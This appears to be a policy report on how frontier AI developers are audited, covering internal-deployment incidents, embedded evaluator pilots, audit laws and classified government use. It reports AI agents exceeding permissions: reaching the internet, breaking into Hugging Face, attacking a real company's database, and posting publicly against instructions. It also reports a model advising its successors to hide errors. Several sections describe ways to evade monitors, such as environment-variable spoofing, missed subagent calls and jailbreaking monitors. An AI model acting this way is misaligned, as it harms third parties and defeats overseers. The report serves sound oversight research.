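Anthropic's incidents happened in cybersecurity tests it ran with an outside company, Irregular. The models reached the internet because a third party's test environment was set up incorrectly, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). An auditor who inspected only the sandboxes Anthropic ran itself would not have found the mistake. The contractor's network logs could have revealed it, if Anthropic or an auditor had the right to read them and someone was assigned to do so.

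An outside test can also miss use by contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic introduced models with filters against biological-weapons requests in May 2025 but did not run the filters on contractors' chats until April 2026. A tester with an ordinary customer account would have correctly found that the filters worked for customers, but would not have seen that contractors' chats were unfiltered. The 133 million figure counts all the unfiltered chats, most of them presumably harmless, not just those with dangerous answers.

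A subsidiary can create the same problem. A developer might move its automated research into a wholly owned company that uses the parent's model. Outside testers brought in by the parent could then examine the right model without ever seeing the tools, data or permissions the subsidiary had given it, much as companies have kept debts out of view in off-balance-sheet entities. A useful record would list every company, contractor and affiliate that can reach the model, along with the contract terms and how much computing each one uses. Computing bills help identify units missing from the list, because those units still have to run the model somewhere.

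### Research, evaluation or deployment

How a company labels its work can determine which safety reviews apply and which models outside testers are invited to examine, and it affects what the company's public statements cover. For example, an agreement to test "deployed" models leaves out a research prototype, and perhaps a released model that staff are running in an evaluation.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example that the labels describe only loosely. It discusses a model built to work alone for very long periods, which a limited group of staff was using under monitoring. In one internal evaluation, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model, a task from a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, the company's chat system. The contest's instructions asked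 entrants to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model submitted its results there instead.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The model had produced a training method good enough for others to build on, so the label "evaluation" is a poor guide to the run's consequences.

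In the same post, dated 20 July, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since it began restoring access to the model several weeks earlier. The same day, its security staff found evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. The statement could still be accurate, because it concerned a limited internal deployment and the break-in happened during evaluations. But it would have badly misled a reader who took it to cover everything OpenAI's models were doing.

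A tester therefore needs records that do not depend on labels. These would show what a model had permission to access and where its output went, such as into the company's code, another model's training data or a public website.

### How long the incidents took to come out

The table gives the dates for five cases. It lists the agents' unauthorised internet use in May separately from the July break-in because OpenAI disclosed them at different times.

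| Case | Setting | When it happened | When the company knew | When outsiders were told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents on the internet without permission | Model training | 26 May 2026 | An internal team saw instances at about that time | Conference talk on 5 August; detailed account on 26 August |
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Cybersecurity evaluation | 11–13 July 2026 | Alert on 19 July; link to the break-in found on 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July; public on 21 July |
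| OpenAI model's post on GitHub | Evaluation during limited internal use | By about 11 May 2026, on Transformer's estimate of the delay | Apparently soon afterwards, since OpenAI quickly closed the submission | 20 July |
| Anthropic models and three organisations | Cybersecurity evaluations with a contractor | The earliest in April 2026 | 24 July | Contractor and organisations notified on 27 July; public on 30 July |
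| Anthropic contractors' chats without filters | Contractor use | May 2025 to April 2026 | Probably by April 2026, when the gap ended | 14 August 2026 |

Meta has also disclosed that a model accessed a real organisation during an evaluation, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

The delays arose at different points. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day it identified the company as a victim of its agents, and told the public the next day. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. In the GitHub case, OpenAI seems to have known almost at once, so nearly all of the delay came after discovery. The contestants who copied the method could see the submission all along, but could not tell from it that an unreleased model had posted it against its instructions.

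Almost all of Anthropic's delay came before anyone at the company noticed the incidents. It began reviewing old test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and found all three the next day. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, points out that the earliest incident had gone undetected for roughly three months. It adds that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

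Random sampling would probably not have caught the three incidents either. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, and only six were involved in the incidents (Willison, 2026). An auditor who drew 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. An automated search of all the records for contact with outside addresses would have been much more likely to find them.

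OpenAI's May case raises the question of whose knowledge counts as the company's. Around 26 May, a team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service. They took the service offline, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not at that time understand the significance of the agents' communication with one another. A statutory deadline that runs from discovery would start at very different times depending on whose knowledge counts, and it would not have started for Anthropic while nobody was looking.

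None of these cases by itself shows that a company chose a checkpoint, contractor or label to avoid scrutiny. OpenAI and Anthropic switched off filters in their cybersecurity tests because the filters would have made it harder to measure what the models could do. Hiring a specialist firm to run such tests is an ordinary way to buy expertise. OpenAI's long silence over the GitHub post is harder to explain, but the company was building new tests and monitoring meanwhile, and it eventually made the episode public itself.

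### What a test of the release version could have caught

The main model in the Hugging Face incident had no release version to test, and neither did the internal research prototype in one of Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic also has no plans to release "Model 2", which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes as more capable than Claude Mythos 5. If outside testing begins only when a company prepares a product, nobody outside the company tests these models.

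GPT-5.6 Sol did have a release version, and a good test of that version without filters could have shown that it was capable of such an attack. Showing that it was inclined to attack would have been harder. OpenAI found that agents used forbidden methods more often when their tasks were difficult and they had longer to work. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. A tester who used only solvable tasks, or stopped each run early, would probably have seen much less of this behavior.

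In the GitHub case, OpenAI's tests before internal use did not reveal the problem. The company then paused access, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session. If OpenAI ever releases a version of that model, outside testers may find that it behaves well. They would learn that the repairs seem to work, but they would learn nothing about the period when staff used the unrepaired model.

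Tests of release versions are most likely to catch problems like those in Anthropic's cases, because two of the three models involved, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, were not research prototypes. In the most serious case, Fortune (2026) reports, Opus 4.7 entered a database belonging to a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and kept attacking after apparent evidence that the system was real. A tester could set up a realistic exercise of that kind and watch what the model did. Anthropic acknowledges that it found no sign of misalignment this severe in its own checks before release. It has since added a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise that a model cannot solve within the rules.

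The UK government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had behaved similarly in the institute's own tests, taking unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately let it access. Outside testers can therefore find this kind of fault when the conditions are realistic enough, though in this case the model also found real systems to act on. They could not have found the mistake in the contractor's environment or the missing filters on contractors' chats by testing a model, because neither was a property of the model.

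Several evaluators want outside testing to start during training. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm". UK AISI had earlier suggested testing at intervals, for instance whenever a model beats the previous best on general benchmarks or gains new tools. Interval testing would catch more than a single test before release, but each round costs money and takes specialists' time, and a developer could still choose which checkpoint to hand over.

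Apollo Research goes further, arguing that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. This argument is persuasive for the research model but less so for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo proposes that outsiders instead examine the training itself, including the tasks and the model's recorded attempts at them, and publish only their conclusion to protect the developer's secrets. To do this properly, they would need access close to an employee's, because the records are too sensitive and too voluminous for a developer to send out. Apollo does such evaluations professionally, so it would benefit from the change.

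## Auditors and evaluators working inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator works at a developer's offices and has nearly the same access as the staff who study the same risks. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute GovAI, the first embedded evaluator at a frontier AI developer was a METR researcher who spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026. In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, and by mid-November both companies had named some. How much these evaluators can find out depends on their contracts, and OpenAI's contracts give them much less than its chief executive promised.

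### From a claim to a published finding

OpenAI's pilot with Apollo Research illustrates the procedure well because both organisations have published many of the pilot's terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work within OpenAI for four months. Their combined working time would be about 35 times what METR had at Anthropic.

An audit of this kind starts from claims that evidence could defeat. OpenAI's post on the pilot sets out four, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter, thezvi:

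- Training gave the models no incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and adversarial testing do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors or reviewers could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

"Subversion" here means that a model works against the mechanisms meant to keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. OpenAI has reason to look for it. UA.News reports in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training advising its future versions to hide errors from users. The claim about internal use is probably the hardest to support. A single log of a model tampering with its monitor would refute it, but Apollo could confirm it only with records of everything the models did.

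Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo may examine only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. If a team ran an unmonitored checkpoint in October and the agreed period started in November, Apollo could truthfully report that it found no subversion, even though nobody outside OpenAI had looked at the October run.

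Within the scope, Apollo gets the relevant code and datasets and can query intermediate checkpoints. It also gets records of reinforcement learning (training in which a model receives rewards for success), including the model's reasoning and rewards where available. Apollo can therefore investigate when a behaviour began and whether training rewarded it, which a tester with only the final checkpoint cannot do. OpenAI may withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

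The rules on talking to employees are tighter. OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

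This rule stops an evaluator from publishing one engineer's mistaken remark as a fact about the company. But it also limits the use of what staff say, which is the best source on hidden use. If an engineer mentions an unlisted deployment over lunch, Apollo can treat the remark only as a lead until it finds a record of the deployment within the agreed scope or persuades OpenAI to confirm it.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal deployment and whether subversive reasoning is detectable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Readers may therefore be unable to check some conclusions, but Apollo can explain how the cuts affect them.

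The last step is escalating disputes and serious findings. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is another of OpenAI's evaluators, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the route. Disagreements over access or redactions go to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce may also raise concerns with the committee directly.

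### How much confidence an audit can give

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how far they can rely on an audit. At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, auditors receive more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues think every frontier AI developer should meet at least AAL-1, and that the leading ones should aim to reach AAL-2 soon.

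AAL-3 and AAL-4 give greater confidence, but Brundage and colleagues consider neither technically or organisationally feasible yet. Auditors can rule out material deception by the company only at AAL-4, the highest level. An AAL-2 audit could miss such deception, for example if a company left an internal model off its list. OpenAI's November pilots seem to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2, because the evaluators see a good deal of non-public information but each studies only one part of the company's work.

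Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal deployment, security and the way companies make safety decisions. They also want each conclusion to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change. Several of them work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain work from the plan.

How quickly a finding goes out of date depends on what the auditor examined. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, argue that findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because models and the methods for getting round their safeguards keep changing. Logging and access controls change more slowly, and the rules on who may approve a deployment change least. A yearly audit might therefore be enough to check who can stop a deployment, but not to check whether the current model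 evades its monitor.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which GovAI published on 21 September, divides the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions. The table gives the options and what Charnock and colleagues recommend.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; agents' security controls and permissions; model alignment | All three as a minimum |
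| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents | All three, on a par with employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they look? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after events, or unannounced | Ongoing work, plus investigations after serious incidents or material changes |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence and legal protection | Both sides agree all four in advance |
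| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears of serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an independent oversight body such as the board, or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board; in time, government if these fail |

Charnock and colleagues would accept periodic visits of flexible length only as an interim arrangement, because internal systems change often. A developer that refuses a request for information should give its reason. The evaluator should keep editorial control and tell readers whether any redaction is material to the conclusions. The developer should then publish which recommendations it will adopt and report on its progress.

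### What evaluators have found inside

METR's exercise at Anthropic tested part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The system covered only traffic from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. METR's researcher found that an agent could make its traffic appear to come from elsewhere by changing one environment variable, a setting that programs read from the system they run on. A bug also caused the system to miss calls to subagents, which handle parts of a task for the main agent. Simple jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model ignore its instructions, worked on the monitors even when the monitors had a warning about the attack.

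METR thought an outsider without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would probably not have spotted the environment-variable flaw. It described the exercise in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which also covered other developers. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR noted that developers vary in how thoroughly they track their internal use of computing power. A company that tracks this poorly would struggle to show an auditor that its list of deployments was complete.

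A similar exercise at OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August and was separate from the six-day investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, and the two had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to escape security limits and act with a user's full permissions. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they did not verify the fixes.

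Both exercises, with one or two outsiders and about three weeks each, found faults that the companies had not known about, which is good evidence that inside access is worth having. The findings don't establish that an agent ever used those faults, and they are weak evidence of what the evaluators would have found in systems they did not examine.

The exercise at OpenAI had stricter publication terms than the later Apollo pilot. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. METR and Redwood had agreed that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that they would not independently disclose the redactions. Readers of the summary therefore could not tell how much was missing. Apollo and Transluce have since improved on these terms by obtaining the right to explain how redactions affect their conclusions.

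Inside access also helps outsiders judge a company's own statistics. Charnock and colleagues point out that OpenAI had reported that its monitoring left out less than 0.1% of internal traffic. Yet its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in. An evaluator on site can ask which activity the company counted as traffic.

### The September pledges and the contracts that followed

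Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, whom he considered key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support without committing their companies to anything.

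Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. This matches the access Amodei pledged.

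Critics object to Anthropic's choice of Accenture as an evaluator. Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, and the two companies run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has not settled its standards for access, reporting and funding, and it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. Accenture can probably supply more people than a small non-profit, which matters because few organisations can do this work. But a harsh report could endanger business worth more to Accenture than the evaluation.

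OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey. METR and OpenAI were still negotiating the scope of a second assessment, which would cover the company's monitoring.

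Transluce has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests of model alignment. It will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and to their raw chains of thought. But the contract bars it from publishing results on internal-only models, so if it finds that such a model lies to its developers, the board committee will read about it but the finding will not be made public.

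Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said the company was giving evaluators deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. She also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally.

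Critics say the contracts fall short of what Altman said. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators have very narrow access, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was Amodei's main reason for wanting embedded evaluators. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, said he had asked colleagues why evaluators were still negotiating for access that Altman had already promised, and that nobody had a good answer.

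The critics are right about the access. Transluce, which signed one of the contracts, writes that its access will not be comparable to "employee-level" access. OpenAI may still intend to widen it. Transluce and OpenAI plan a follow-up assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, covering more models and how test results influence release decisions. Whether that assessment happens, and on what terms, will be better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than either side's description of the pilots.

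### Audits that governments require or encourage

The pledges and pilots are voluntary, and so is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories risk embarrassment but no fine if they ignore it. Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed it in late September 2026 and committed to independent external auditors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's statement that it agreed under the Accord to independent assessments of its "safety controls". That phrase could include controls on internal models, and OpenAI counts its pilots, which focus on training and internal use, towards the commitment. The statement doesn't mention models OpenAI supplies to government.

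Illinois's SB 315 goes further by making audits compulsory from January 2028. As Charnock and colleagues quote it, a large frontier developer must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". The auditor checks compliance with the section that requires developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them.

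These provisions do not distinguish between models sold to customers and models used by staff, which supports reading them to cover internal use. But a compliance audit mostly checks whether a company has done what it said it would do, so if a developer's framework barely covers internal models, the auditor has little to examine. The quoted provisions also do not mention government work. The duty applies to developers regardless of who their customers are, but Illinois cannot give an auditor a federal security clearance. An annual audit also falls well short of the continuous work that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

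California legislators have considered bills about the auditors themselves. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over injury or damage. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct. Neither bill would by itself have required developers to give auditors access to their internal models or government work, but the register could make it easier to find an independent auditor for the Illinois audits.

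The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators conduct model evaluations. It also requires them to make someone responsible for assuring the board, or an equivalent body, that the company manages systemic risk adequately. Gomez and colleagues point out that a company may give this assurance role to its own staff. They found in late 2025 that external assurance still did not cover most risks from internal use before release.

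For government work, Brundage and colleagues propose the more direct method of writing audit requirements into public contracts, with especially strong requirements for high-stakes areas such as defence. A purchasing agency can make an audit a condition of sale even where no statute requires one. It could also arrange the security clearances that auditors need.

### Payment, scope, security and the power to act

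Most auditors depend on the company they audit. Accenture depends on Anthropic for fees and joint business. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond the cost of computing, equipment and workspace. METR also worked unpaid when it assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, but Anthropic could review and edit the published summary before METR approved the final text. Goodfire is unusual in that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and it declined, according to a report in The Information cited by Mowshowitz.

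Companies pay their financial auditors too, as defenders of paid auditing can point out, but Brundage and colleagues reply that such arrangements carry risks. They call for auditors to disclose financial ties, for standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and for research into other ways to pay auditors. Refusing payment solves only part of the problem, because an unpaid evaluator still needs the company's permission to come back. A pooled fund, or a regulator that assigns auditors to companies, would address both payment and permission to return.

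OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who will work on its premises, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. There is a respectable precedent in nuclear inspection, where states must consent to the individual inspectors whom the International Atomic Energy Agency sends to their sites. A company could use this power to keep out critics, but that is less worrying if the evaluator can publish how often the company rejects people.

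Narrow scope is a more serious weakness, because a company can direct evaluators towards systems it has already repaired. However, it lets a small team examine one training run thoroughly, when the same team could examine a whole company only superficially. A company-wide audit would also cost far more than the Hugging Face investigation, which took six days on site instead of the planned two and used about $400,000 of computing credits for AI-assisted analysis.

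A reasonable compromise is to start with a narrow scope and a right to follow the evidence beyond it. Transluce may ask for more access, and although OpenAI decides whether to grant it, Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Readers can then see the refusals, but Transluce can only request things it knows enough to ask about, so access to Slack and to unapproved staff matters more than it may seem.

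Developers worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. At OpenAI, researchers from METR and Redwood had an escort and used company devices that never left the building. Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site can be safer than remote testing, because the developer doesn't have to send sensitive access credentials over the internet. They suggest that evaluators wait before joining a competitor, as some senior bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. OpenAI's protocols include such cooling-off periods. With strict enough rules, an evaluator might be less likely to pass on secrets than an employee who can move straight to a rival.

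A drawback of these precautions is that an employee may not speak freely in front of an escort. A company could instead rely more on an internal audit team that reports to its board. Gomez and colleagues think in-house teams reduce the risk of leaks but raise greater doubts about independence. They favour combining an internal head of audit with outside specialists.

The legal risk is harder to reduce. An American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could do the same with an AI evaluator's findings. If evaluation stays voluntary, only the companies that volunteer face this risk. Charnock and colleagues fear that this could discourage careful developers while protecting those that refuse, which is one of the better arguments for making audits compulsory.

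The published terms let evaluators warn people, but not stop a training run or withdraw a model from staff. Transluce's full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, which reviews OpenAI's deployment decisions and so can act on them. The committee is part of the foundation's board, which makes it separate from management but not from the organisation. Outside authority lies with bodies such as the office of California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in the same week as the agreements. According to ITPro, he described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

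Charnock and colleagues propose that serious concerns eventually go to a government body if a company's own governance fails to address them. Some developers will object that staff will cooperate less with an evaluator who might call the regulator. That concern is fair for minor faults, but much weaker when a company has known of a serious danger for months and its board has done nothing. Evaluators should at least return to test the repairs, which METR and Redwood had not done when they published.

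### What an evaluator without clearance can learn

An embedded evaluator needs more than the developer's consent to see classified work. In US facilities approved for sensitive compartmented information, a tightly controlled category of intelligence, visitors hand over their personal devices and cleared staff escort anyone without a clearance at all times. Charnock and colleagues mention these rules as a model for protecting trade secrets. The same rules could prevent an evaluator without a clearance from learning anything about the work in such a facility, even if she knows her host company has one.

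The four assessments OpenAI has announced concern training, testing and internal use, and their published descriptions do not include work for government. An evaluator with a wider scope could learn a good deal from the company's unclassified work. For example, she might find that engineers had prepared a checkpoint with weaker refusal training for a government customer. If her contract allowed it, she could test a copy, compare it with the version the company sells to the public, read the company's safety assessment and find out who approved the transfer.

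Once a model is on a classified network, an auditor at the company that built it cannot see what officials ask it to do, which databases and tools they have connected to it, or whether it has misbehaved. If officials have trained it further on classified data, the model in use is no longer the one she tested. Her conclusions would apply only to the checkpoint as it was when it left the company.

The ordinary terms of these contracts can also hide whether information is being withheld because it is classified. OpenAI, for example, may withhold information from Apollo because of security risks. An evaluator who gets that answer may be unable to tell whether the reason is a classified programme or a worry about hackers. A cleared employee cannot lawfully tell her, and the company cannot publicly attest to a classified fact.

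Following the recommendation that developers give reasons for each refusal would help here. Even a label such as "government restriction" would show readers where the audit stopped, without describing the programme. If the programme's existence is secret, that label might reveal too much. The evaluator would then need a clearance and a need-to-know, and the government, not the company, decides whether she gets them.

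## Frontier models on classified government networks

Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first company to deploy frontier models on classified US networks. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, list intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the reported uses of Anthropic's Claude models. The public knows about such work mostly from announcements, press reports and litigation between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026.

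### From the contract to the logs

The process starts with a contract, and the public may learn little about it beyond its announced value. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). According to Harris and Cho, the only Anthropic contract on the government's public spending website is an $18,960 award from the State Department. The news outlet The Intercept had to sue for the Pentagon records behind Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

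The developer then prepares a version for government. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, and said the models would refuse less often when working with classified material. For example, an analyst reading messages about a bomb plot needs a model that will discuss bombs. The developer can test this version before handing it over, but it can't test changes that officials or another contractor make afterwards.

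Next, someone has to host the model. The Pentagon's classified networks SIPRNet and JWICS are air-gapped, meaning cut off from outside networks, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*. A developer can't reach a model there over the internet. Users may also get the model through another company. Until 2026 Claude ran inside Maven, the software company Palantir's military intelligence and targeting system, so Palantir may have known more than Anthropic about how officers used Claude.

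Before anyone can use a system on a classified network, a senior official must sign an authorisation to operate. By signing, the official accepts the remaining security risk of running that system on that network. Reviewers look mainly at security issues such as access controls and known vulnerabilities. They can approve a system as secure without asking whether the model misleads its users or whether a planned use is lawful. A new version of the model may need another review, so a classified network can be running a model that the developer has already replaced elsewhere.

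Once officials start using the model, the agency holds the logs. It may record every prompt and answer, or only who logged on and when. The table shows what each party can normally see, though a contract can give the developer more access.

| Step | Developer | Agency | Inspectors with clearance | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The terms it signed | All the terms | All the terms, on request | The announcement and perhaps the maximum value |
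| Adapted version | Its own training and tests | The version it received and its own changes | The agency's records of both | Perhaps that a government version exists |
| Hosting | What the host tells it | Where and how the model runs | The same, if briefed into the programme | Sometimes the host's name |
| Authorisation to operate | The parts it helped to prepare | The whole file | The whole file, if briefed | Usually nothing |
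| Users | Rough numbers, if the customer shares them | Who has access | The same, if briefed | Occasional figures in speeches |
| Logs | Nothing, unless its cleared staff have access | Whatever it chose to record | The same, if briefed | Nothing |

The agency's own view can also be incomplete. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, has found weaknesses in how the Pentagon lists its AI projects. Unauthorised use is even harder to count. According to IBTimes UK, WIRED reported in October 2026 that an Accenture contractor had connected a personal Claude agent to an unclassified Pentagon system for about two months. Accenture says independent investigators found the allegations without merit.

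### What the developer stops learning

A developer can learn from how people use its public service by counting refusals, checking which answers users mark as bad, looking for signs of misuse and comparing a new version with the old one on real work. On a closed network, that information stays with the agency. Suppose a model starts to invent details when it summarises long messages in a rare dialect. Analysts may notice and complain to the host's help desk, but the engineers who could fix the fault don't hear about it. If the analysts don't notice, the invented details go into intelligence reports.

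The developer also loses the ability to check whether the government follows its terms. If a contract bans mass domestic surveillance, for example, the developer can't read the queries that would violate the ban.

Employees with clearances can restore some of this. If the agency agrees, they can read samples of the logs, run the company's tests on the version in use and look for changes since it left the company. After officials remove the classified details, these employees can also describe a fault to colleagues without clearances, who might, for example, reproduce the dialect problem using made-up messages.

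An AI developer's cleared employees see only the programmes officials have briefed them on, and they can't lawfully report a forbidden use to a chief executive who lacks the same access. They also depend on the goodwill of the customer they are checking. A contract could reduce this dependence by giving them a fixed right to sample logs and a route to a cleared official outside the programme, such as an inspector general.

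### The dispute over Claude

In contract talks with the Pentagon, Anthropic asked that the military not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons, because it considers current models too unreliable for them, or for mass surveillance of Americans, which it calls a violation of fundamental rights. The Pentagon rejected the terms and insisted that defence software be available for "all lawful purposes", as Vincent reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

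On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. The same day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk. The government normally reserves that label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

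A respectable argument for the Pentagon's position is that an elected government, unlike a software supplier, answers to voters and courts for how it fights. The department also replied that its own guidelines already prohibit using AI for mass surveillance or letting it decide by itself to kill someone, according to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*.

The government's practical worry was that Claude might refuse to work during an operation and people would die as a result. In court, the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use. Both points appear in the law firm Steptoe's summary of the case, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

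Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, describes a wider conflict than Anthropic does. He told CNBC that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, restrictions that would affect many of the Pentagon's suppliers. The accounts may differ because Michael was describing Anthropic's general terms, while Anthropic was describing only the exceptions still in dispute.

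Anthropic's better argument is that the department can rewrite its own guidelines and, on a classified network, is the main judge of whether it has followed them. A promise to use a model lawfully has the same weakness, because government lawyers will often decide in secret what the law allows. BGR reports that Anthropic feared officials would exploit loopholes in the existing guidelines.

Anthropic was poorly placed to check whether its contractual limits were being followed. A contractual limit works only if someone can see how the model is used, whereas a refusal built into the model takes effect even when nobody is watching, which is why such refusals worry commanders. Anthropic evidently heard of one potential operation in time to object, but it had no guarantee that it would hear about others.

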